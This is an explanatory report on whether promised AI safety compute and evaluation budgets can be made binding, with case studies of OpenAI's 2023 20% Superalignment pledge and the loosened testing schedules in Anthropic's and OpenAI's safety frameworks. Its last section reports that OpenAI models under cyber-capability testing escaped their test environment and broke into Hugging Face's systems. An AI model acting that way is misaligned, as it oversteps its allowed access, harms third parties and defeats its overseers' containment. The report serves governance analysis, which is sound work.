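# Can budgets promised in advance for AI safety and evaluation be made binding?

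## What it takes for a promised budget to bind

Companies that build advanced AI and governments concerned about it often announce in advance what they will spend on safety. They may promise a share of a company's computer chips, a sum for a public testing body, or a number of weeks for testing before each release. By the time the spending is due, the promiser may have more pressing uses for the same resources, and often nobody outside has the power to object. A promised budget binds if the promiser will deliver it even after coming to prefer something else. AI developers have only a few years of experience with such promises, while legislatures, regulators and courts have decades, in fields from foreign aid to the dismantling of nuclear reactors.

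### What safety compute and testing buy

Safety compute is computing capacity, counted in chip-hours or arithmetic operations, that a developer uses for work meant to make AI systems safe. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that such work has to catch systems that produce false but convincing output, make AI systems behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and explain what goes on inside models that developers can so far test only by trial and error. They argued that training bigger models does not solve these problems, so somebody has to work on them deliberately.

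An evaluation budget is the compute, staff, time and model access that a developer or public body sets aside for testing an AI system for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in the test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further improvement. A developer that halves its evaluation budget therefore gets no warning, and its test report will probably just list fewer dangers.

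Chips promised to safety research can also do other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory whose capacity has three competing uses: serving customers, capability research (which makes models stronger) and safety research. All three are short of chips at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which told investors that its customers want more compute than it has. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. Chip time used for safety research earns none of that revenue. Yet serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending, and most of the rest went to training, research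 and internal use, so safety research's strongest competitor for chips is probably the development of the next model.

Competition increases the temptation to break the promise, because a developer that moves chips from capability research to safety slows itself down a little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

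Bengio and colleagues proposed that major technology companies and public funders give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. VentureBeat covered the proposal in October 2023, a week before governments met for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and *Science* published the final paper in May 2024. No major developer or public funder appears to have adopted the proposal. Gan cites Anthropic's own estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Compute is only part of a research budget and a week is a short sample, but 6% is far below a third.

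### Why sincere promises break

A developer may make a promise sincerely and still break it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how this happens to governments through time inconsistency, where a plan that is best when it is announced is no longer the planner's best choice when it is time to carry it out.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it could say that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But everyone can see that once houses stand there, the government's best course will be to protect them. So people build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. The government's best course changes because its original plan counted the effect of future policy on where people would build, and once they have built, there is no such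 effect left to count. This happens even though the government is neither foolish nor dishonest and learns nothing new.

A laboratory can face the same problem. Suppose it announces in January what share of next year's compute will go to safety, and it already expects a rival to release a strong model by then. If people believe the promise, the laboratory gains goodwill, so safety researchers take jobs there and legislators put off a bill. The numbers here are invented and the units are arbitrary.

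| | 20% for safety | 5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill, if people believe the promise | 12 | 3 |
| Value of the safety research to the laboratory | 8 | 4 |
| Lost sales and slower capability research, after the rival's release | −12 | −3 |
| **Total in January** | **8** | **4** |
| **Total once the goodwill is in hand** | **−4** | **1** |

In January the laboratory counts all three rows and prefers 20%, by 8 to 4. By the time the rival's model comes out, the researchers have signed their contracts and the legislators have moved on to other business. The laboratory has that goodwill whatever it does next, so it counts only the second and third rows and now prefers 5%, by 1 to −4. If the rival had released nothing, the third row might have been −4 and −1, and the laboratory would have kept to 20% voluntarily, by 4 to 3. So a developer that keeps its promises in years without a rival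 release gives only weak evidence of what it will do after one.

Outsiders can make the same calculation. If recruits and legislators expect 5%, an announcement of 20% earns only 3 units of goodwill, and the laboratory finishes with 4 units instead of the 8 it could have had if it were unable to cut. The table also shows how strong a remedy has to be. Cutting gains the laboratory 5 units, so any arrangement that penalizes a cut by more than 5 units will keep the share at 20%, and the laboratory will never incur the penalty. Reputational damage provides part of this penalty, since a developer that breaks one promise will find it harder to convince people of the next, but only if outsiders can tell that it broke the first.

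Another remedy targets the rival's release itself. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, suggests that where a measure is costly for a laboratory to take alone, each should commit to it on condition that all the other leading laboratories assure it they will do the same. This would reduce the cost in the table's third row. But each rival's assurance is also a promise, which it will be tempted to break for the same reasons.

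The example leaves out the possibility that the laboratory learns something unexpected. It might learn from a release that the planned safety research was pointless, and then cutting that research would be right. Any rule firm enough to prevent the bad cuts will also prevent some good ones, which is the usual trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

### Four ways to fail

In *open revision*, the promiser publicly replaces a commitment with a weaker one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Those commitments were about pausing development, but a company can rewrite a spending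 pledge in the same way. Because the revision is public, critics can at least compare the old text with the new.

With *quiet non-delivery*, they have nothing to compare. The promise stays on the website while the chips go to other work. Even people inside the company may not know this is happening. In its filing, as Gan quotes it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans and assesses as a total, without separating the workloads. The 6% estimate for safety is based on best-effort labels for a single week. A company that keeps its accounts like this could fall well short of a promised share without anyone deciding to break the promise.

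*Relabelling* means meeting a spending promise by counting existing or other work as the promised kind. The one-third proposal would be quite open to this, because its list of qualifying work runs from interpreting models to reducing bias and defending against misuse. A company could get much of the way to a third by counting security and content moderation that its products need anyway. Some cases are hard to judge even in good faith. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, and legitimate safety research can itself make models more capable. This ambiguity seems to matter a good deal in Gan's model. In one scenario, a regulator must set the compute shares before knowing how safety research works, and its choice could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9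 percentage points higher than a better-informed choice would. Learning whether safety work also advances capability would remove that error entirely, while learning whether safety research is weakly productive would not reduce it. The figures depend on assumed risks, so the ranking of these two questions is more useful than the exact numbers.

A developer can also keep its promise exactly while the *base* (the quantity the promised share is taken from) shrinks relative to the whole. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% covered only the compute the company had secured by then. If a laboratory sets aside 20 of its 100 chips and its total then quadruples every year, safety has 5% of the chips after one year (20 of 400) and 1.25% after two (20 of 1,600). In general, if the total grows by a factor *g* each year, a share *p* of a fixed base falls to *p*/*g*^*t* of the total after *t* years.

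Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but cautions that spending is not the same as chips and that Anthropic was among the fastest-growing laboratories. Even if a laboratory only doubled in size every year, a fixed budget would fall from 20% to 5% of its total in two years. The laboratory would not have to break its promise to reach 5%, as the one in the table did.

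### What the law presumes

Promised budgets are easy to undo because a legislature can normally repeal its own laws. A spending target enacted this year may bind ministers and agencies, but next year's majority can remove it by an ordinary vote. Entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal or amend than an ordinary rule, usually requires a constitutional provision, and the spending caps set by the US Congress had none.

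A company's board can normally change the company's plans. Directors who approve a budget in January can approve a different one in June, and publishing the first does not by itself prevent this. AI Lab Watch urges laboratories to distinguish their plans from binding commitments, since readers can easily mistake one for the other.

An unusual corporate form changes who sits on the board and what it must consider, but it does not fix a budget. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. However, a board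 could meet its duty to balance these interests whether it spent 3% or 30% on safety.

Companies bind themselves when they sign contracts, because the other party can sue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. The contracts may allow some exits, but a supplier who goes unpaid has a legal claim. An internal safety team generally has no such claim when its budget shrinks, so that budget is among the easiest to cut in a bad year.

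### Five questions

How far a promised budget escapes these defaults depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **What exactly is the promise?** A usable answer includes an amount, a base, a date and a definition of what counts. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and committed themselves to monitoring their models, with internal controls and independent auditors. As Gan observes, the accord sets no compute for safety research. A signatory could cut its safety compute to nothing without breaching any figure in it.

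2. **Who can change it?** The promiser may be able to do so alone and overnight, or may need another body's consent or have to wait. Kydland and Prescott wanted changes to policy rules to be slow and difficult in all but emergencies, and suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. A laboratory under a delay like that could not answer last week's release by cutting this week's safety compute. The exception for emergencies is an escape clause, a stated condition under which the promiser may lawfully suspend the commitment, and much depends on who decides that there is an emergency.

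3. **What does a change cost them?** The cost may come as forfeited money, a lost licence, an awkward vote or bad publicity. It has to exceed what the promiser gains by cutting, and that gain is largest just after a rival's release. A penalty that looks ample in a quiet year may be far too small when it matters.

4. **Who would notice?** Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious. A journalist can spot an open revision by reading two documents. Quiet non-delivery shows up only in records of how the company used its chips, and to catch relabelling an auditor also needs the expertise to judge what counts as safety research.

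5. **Who can compel performance?** An employee or reporter who discovers a shortfall can publicise it, which makes the cut more expensive. Getting the money spent takes someone with a legal claim or with control of the funds, such as a party to a contract, a regulator acting under a statute, or a trustee who already holds the money.

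## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute, 2023 to 2026

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. The team aimed to work out within four years how to make a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than humans, follow human intentions. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. The company says it is keeping the pledge, while people who worked with the team say OpenAI never kept it. The pledge is worded loosely enough that both sides can believe they are right.

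### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, describing what the compute is for slightly differently each time. It first announces a team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it dedicates the same 20% "over the next four years" to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment. OpenAI calls the new team its main bet in basic research but expects many other teams to contribute. The opening alone suggests that the compute was for the team, but the whole post supports a looser reading, in which OpenAI promised the compute for work on the problem and the team was the largest of several groups doing that work.

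A few weeks later, Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the compute "secured to date", of which OpenAI had pledged 20%, meant everything the company could use at the time plus everything it had on order. He said the company wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious, but that a much larger one would have made people doubt whether OpenAI could deliver it and still train leading models. When Filan asked whether the proportion would hold as new chips arrived, Leike said it depended on how things went. He said the team might need much less than 20%, or might need more and have to ask for it.

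Many readers missed that the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes chips the company had yet to buy. Pledging a fifth of everything OpenAI would own by 2027 would have been a far bigger promise.

The pledge also had no schedule, although the research plan suggested one. The team intended to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it. Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques would make such a system trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building it within three, so the team would probably need most of its chips near the end. Leike told Filan that the team was still working out how to use them wisely, and that the pledge mattered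 because it assured the researchers they would have the compute if the plan worked.

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. The following week, Kahn's *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn cited half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work.

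According to these people, the team drew its chips from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. A group that needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

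One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The source also said the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then got his job back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing inside the company to argue for its compute. If they are right, the pledge depended on one executive's influence. Another source disagreed and said the problem had been there from the start, which would mean OpenAI never began to deliver.

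Much less has been said on the record. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", but the posts Kahn quotes contain no percentage. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him in reply and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones, a shift away from the kind of research the pledge had named.

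Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because some feared for their jobs and others for their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that the company was removing it. The six sources gave roughly the same account, which is fairly strong evidence that the team was short of chips. It is weaker evidence of the size of the shortage, because all six knew about it from the team's side and Kahn cites no internal records.

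### OpenAI's reply to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman with twelve questions. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If it did, they wanted to know what steps it would take, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

The senators had misquoted the pledge. They left out "secured to date", which turned a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 into a share of all its compute, and they replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied around the start of August. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the compute it "had secured" in July 2023, which corrected the first change, but he kept the senators' broader purpose. The commitment, he wrote, covered AI safety over a multi-year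 period and "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". He added that OpenAI was still upholding it, but gave no figure for the compute used so far. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* then described the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, again omitting the limit to compute secured by July 2023.

Kwon was partly right about the history. In the 2023 post, OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, and Leike, talking to Filan that July, first said the compute was for "this effort" and then corrected himself to "the effort of aligning superintelligence". Critics who say OpenAI promised the whole 20% to one team go beyond what it wrote. But the post does not support Kwon's change to the compute's purpose. OpenAI wrote there that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on making current models such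 as ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Kwon's wording combined that existing work with superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had treated as separate.

### The report of 1 to 2%

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the reporters that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute instead of the pledged 20%. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *OpenAI #16*, published in his newsletter, thezvi.

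The reporters also say that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, at least one senior executive considered the pledge undeliverable while it was still on the company's website. Leike, speaking on the record, called the announcement "a pretty effective retention tool". The goodwill in the previous section's example included retention, and a company has already gained much of that benefit by the time the researchers find out how many chips they will get.

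The remark about old chips matters for measurement as well as morale. Suppose a company gives safety 20 of its 100 chips, and each of those 20 does a third as many operations per hour as each of the others. Safety then has 20% of the chips but only about 8% of the operations. OpenAI's pledge did not specify a unit, so it could be measured in either chips or operations. A promise based on the chips secured by July 2023 also becomes less valuable over time, because by 2026 those chips are likely to be among the slowest the company runs.

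### A fixed base in a growing fleet

The growth of OpenAI's fleet makes the missing schedule more important. Suppose the fleet has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples every year. If the pledge means a fifth of the original chips for as long as the pledge lasts, safety research gets 20 units each year. If it means a fifth of the original fleet's output for one year, spread evenly over four years, safety research gets 5 units each year. The last row of the table shows one version of the back-loaded plan that Kahn's source described.

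| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The fleet supplies 4,000 units of computing over the four years (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700). Twenty units a year total 80, or 2% of that, and five units a year total 20, or 0.5%. So if the fleet grows at this rate, even the most generous reading of a 20% pledge amounts to only 2% of the company's compute. The real growth rate may have been different.

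This affects how much the *New Yorker* figure proves. The team existed for ten months, all within the table's first year. If the 1 to 2% is a share of a fleet still close to 100 units, the team had 1 or 2 units, well below both the 20 it would have had with 20% from the start and the 5 it would have had under an even spread over the years. If it is a share of the fleet in the team's last months, when the fleet might already have grown towards 300 units, the team had 3 to 6 units, a range that includes the even spread's 5. The quoted passage does not give a date for the measurement. The anonymous accounts therefore contradict almost everyone's reading of the announcement, that the team would get 20% from the start, but they cannot rule out that OpenAI was keeping the pledge under a much weaker reading.

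OpenAI could also still be on schedule. On the most lenient interpretation of the pledge, most of the compute is not due until July 2027, four years after the announcement. Leike's research plan gives that interpretation some support. However, a company that planned to deliver most of the compute near the end of the period would presumably have told the team when to expect its chips, and Kahn's source says nobody did.

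The base may have made early delivery impossible. It included chips on order, so 20% of it was more than 20% of the machines OpenAI was running in July 2023. If only half of the 100 units had been installed, 20 units would have been 40% of the machines in use. When Murati reportedly called the commitment unrealistic, she may have meant something like this, or simply that the products needed the chips.

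### Which work counts

How much of the pledged compute OpenAI has delivered also depends on what it counts as safety work. Three kinds of work show how much the total can change with the definition.

**Training from human feedback** is the method that turned raw language models into usable chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. It is reasonable to call this safety work. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) describes it as one of the three pillars of OpenAI's alignment research before the Superalignment team existed. But after ChatGPT's success the method became product development. Leike told Filan that the work had moved to other teams and occupied probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. He also said it had made models much more commercially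 valuable, so OpenAI would need it whether or not it had promised anything. This work does not count toward the pledge as worded in the 2023 post, which lists improvements to current models separately and argues that training from human feedback will not scale to systems that people cannot supervise. Research into extending the method does count, for example by having AI systems help people judge difficult answers. Under the wording of Kwon's letter, OpenAI could include all of it.

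Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, counts toward the pledge under either wording. The 2023 post includes an automated version of it in the plan. This research can also require a lot of compute. In one project Leike described, his colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and then used language models to score the explanations. He liked this work partly because a laboratory could make progress on it by using more compute. A shortage of chips therefore limits it quite directly.

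**Product moderation** covers the filters and classifiers that stop a chatbot from helping with crimes or producing banned content. The 2023 post lists protection against misuse as existing work that the new team would add to, so moderation falls outside the original pledge, but it fits easily within "safety efforts happening across our company". The compute used for moderation also grows with sales, because there are more conversations to check. A company that counts moderation could therefore report rising safety compute in a year when it did no additional research.

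Kwon's statement and the four people's figure of 1 to 2% could both be true if OpenAI met its promise by relabelling existing work. Suppose a company uses 2 of every 100 units of compute for superalignment research, including interpretability, 8 for training from human feedback and 10 for moderation. It has dedicated 2% of its compute under the July 2023 wording and 20% under the August 2024 wording, with no change in how the compute is used. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

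A sensible definition could include some work with commercial value. Some of the most useful safety research might also improve products, and excluding it would push researchers towards work nobody uses. It may be better to count only compute that the company would not have spent without the pledge. That would clearly exclude moderation and most training from human feedback, but include most interpretability research. However, only the company knows what it would have done without the pledge.

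### How researchers get compute now

OpenAI's top executives still seem to decide how compute is allocated. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a *Financial Times* report from early 2026 that draws on ten current and former employees, describes researchers applying to senior leaders for computing "credits" before starting a project. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the image and video generators felt neglected. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who wanted to work on models that keep learning after training, left in January 2026 after executives refused him more staff and compute, according to people close to him. People familiar with the dispute said the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing approach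 was more promising.

These complaints show that executives allocate credits according to what they think matters most. None of them is about compute for safety research, so they are not evidence that safety was losing out in 2025. But the executives' priorities can change quickly. In December 2025, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. A rival's release also made the laboratory in the previous section's example want to cut its safety share.

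Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the account. He said long-term, foundational research still got the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment, across hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. His statement and the complaints could both be true if most of that research concerns language models. His public claim about a share of compute also suggests that OpenAI can at least estimate how it divides its chips between broad kinds of work. Chen did not define foundational research or say how much of it was about safety.

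A fixed share is hard to keep when leaders judge each request for compute on its merits, because safety's share is then just the sum of the requests they approve, and they may never check the total. To guarantee 20%, the company would have to set chips aside before anyone applied for them and let only safety researchers use them, even in a week when another team had a better use for them. Some of those chips would occasionally sit idle. Executives who had just declared a code red would find that hard to accept, so the reserve would need protection from the people who run the rest of the company's compute.

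### Who publishes a safety share

No large developer appears to regularly publish the share of its compute that goes to safety. The most systematic comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to June 3, 2026. None of the indicators measures safety compute. For technical safety research, the institute tracks what the companies publish, so a company with many papers can do well regardless of how much of its compute went to that research.

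The institute also surveyed the companies, asking each to list its technical safety teams and their approximate number of full-time staff. It asked them to separate immediate product safety, such as training from human feedback and safety classifiers, from forward-looking research such as interpretability, which is close to the distinction that OpenAI's pledge needed. OpenAI listed subteams and projects, from interpretability to dangerous capability evaluations, and Anthropic also named several teams, but neither gave staff numbers. In the published answers, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount, reporting ten or more people working on product safety. The institute notes that it cannot independently verify the answers, so any figure for the share of resources devoted to safety would have been only as reliable as the company's own records.

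Anthropic has come closest to publishing a share, with an estimate, cited by Gan, of about 6% of research compute for one week of 2026. The *New Yorker* figure is a share of all OpenAI's compute, so the two are not directly comparable. If research took half of a company's chips, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the whole. OpenAI told the institute about a $25 billion commitment by OpenAI's foundation, but that is a promise of money, not compute, and the foundation is a separate body. The 20% overhead for monitoring that came up in 2026 is unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

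### The five questions

OpenAI's pledge gave a percentage, a base, a period and a purpose, which is more than most voluntary commitments contain. It did not specify the unit, the schedule or what work would qualify. If the base is 100 units of compute, the lack of a schedule alone allows first-year use to be anywhere from about 1 unit to 20. The lack of a definition of qualifying work could plausibly change the total by a factor of ten.

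OpenAI's executives can change the pledge on their own. In the documented example, Kwon's letter widened the pledge's purpose without any sign of a vote, a notice period or outside consent. Kahn's sources describe a quarterly reassessment, which would give executives sixteen chances in four years to lower the figure without having to announce it.

Changing the pledge brought OpenAI bad publicity, a letter from five senators and perhaps the loss of some of its researchers. When Leike resigned, he complained about compute, but also about a safety culture that had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so it is hard to say how much the pledge had to do with his leaving. These consequences came at least ten months after the announcement, which had already helped OpenAI recruit and retain staff. They do not seem to have held the company back much. By early 2026 investors valued it at $500 billion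 and 800 million people used ChatGPT.

People on the team noticed the shortfall, but they could put their shares at risk by speaking about it. Everyone else had to wait until they did. In 2023 Leike told Filan that an audit of a laboratory's AI systems has to be independent of the laboratory, because it is easy to convince yourself of what you have an incentive to believe. The same argument applies to an audit of how the laboratory uses its chips. An outside auditor would need the usage records and an agreed list of what counts toward the 20%, and OpenAI did not promise to provide either.

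Apparently nobody can make OpenAI deliver the compute it pledged. The researchers had no contract for the chips, and the team that might have pressed the claim no longer exists. The senators set a deadline for answers but did not order OpenAI to produce its records, so when Kwon replied that the company was keeping its word, they had no figures to contradict him.

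## Evaluation schedules, monitoring and outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. These policies rarely specify an amount of money or computing chips. But a developer that promises to test at set intervals also commits to the staff, compute and delay that each round requires, so a testing schedule is a kind of evaluation budget. Anthropic and OpenAI both published schedules in 2023 and later loosened them. In 2026 OpenAI added monitoring whose cost rises with the work it covers, and invited outside researchers to work inside the company.

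### Anthropic's testing intervals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous capabilities each time the model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted upwards when better algorithms get more out of each operation. Anthropic also promised tests every three months, because developers can make a model more capable after the main training run without using much more compute.

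A compute trigger makes testing keep up with development. If a developer's models grow 64-fold in effective compute, a fourfold trigger requires three rounds of tests (4 × 4 × 4 = 64) and a twofold trigger requires six, whether the growth takes one year or five. However, the trigger does not set the size of each round, so a company could stay on schedule while doing less and less testing in each round.

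The second version, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the other interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing. That is plausible, but the change also doubled the time a model could improve between tests. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, which it had discovered in its own compliance review and considered a minimal risk. The delay was trivial, and a company that reports one probably keeps decent records. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding it, since they could not see when the three months began.

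In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In February 2026 the company rebuilt the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and weakened the promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

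Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the weaker pause commitments "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Their disapproval is not surprising, since the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it could have made the same argument against stopping alone then. The new condition, that the company has a significant lead, is also least likely to be met just after a rival releases a strong model, which is when a company is most tempted to cut safety work.

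### OpenAI's schedule in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, which required evaluations after smaller increases in compute than Anthropic's policy did. Under the version that replaced it in April 2025, a model reaches a *High* threshold when it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a *Critical* threshold when it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

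| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before a release or major internal use that might reach a threshold; during development only if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
| Reports to the board | Monthly, unless leaders change the interval | The board's safety committee can require them |
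| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results, at intervals OpenAI chooses | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and a tester is available |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | No longer a priority |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives some reasons for these changes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could gain new abilities with less training than earlier models needed, so OpenAI was releasing better models more often. It therefore wanted automated tests it could run quickly on every model, with slower expert studies to check the tests' results. It replaced the drills with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

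Reasoning models weaken the case for a compute trigger, since a model might become dangerous before its compute doubles. That is a reason to add another trigger alongside it, such as a jump in test scores during training, but OpenAI instead made testing during development depend on its own forecasts. Someone who could see the compute records could tell when a test was overdue under the 2023 rule, but under the 2025 rule they would have to argue with OpenAI about what it should have forecast.

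Faster testing also makes it harder to tell whether an evaluation budget has shrunk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new version came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". OpenAI's framework doesn't set a budget in either weeks or number of tests. If automated tests find the same dangers in a week that people used to find in a month, a budget in weeks would show a cut of about three quarters even though the review is just as effective, while a budget in number of tests might show an increase.

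OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. It said the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules would deal with political manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that much of the problem needs a response from society but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. Under the 2023 version of the framework, a model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Whether or not OpenAI was right about the risk, the framework no longer required it to test for persuasion once the category was removed, so a developer can reduce its evaluation budget by dropping a category without shortening any test.

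### If a rival ships without safeguards

The 2025 version lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards in response to another developer. The clause applies if that developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" it. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
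- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unguarded system raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can help. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company may prevent little by refusing. This depends on the two models being close substitutes. If OpenAI's model is cheaper, easier to use or better at one step of the attack, relaxing its safeguards could still add considerable risk.

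Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI requires safeguards of strength 8 and a rival releases a comparable system with strength 3. The last condition would allow OpenAI to go down to just above 3, and every other developer with the same clause could follow. The condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but lets that company determine how low OpenAI can go. The first condition might keep OpenAI's safeguards stronger, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, just after a competitor's release. Weaker safeguards would probably also mean less testing, because under the framework OpenAI assesses how well each safeguard works.

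This is a fairly well-drafted escape clause. It specifies the event that activates it and requires a public statement, so OpenAI would violate its terms by using it in secret. But no one outside the company decides whether the conditions hold.

### The rewrite of August 2026

When OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework, it had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It said it would halt further development until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

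In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its testing and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

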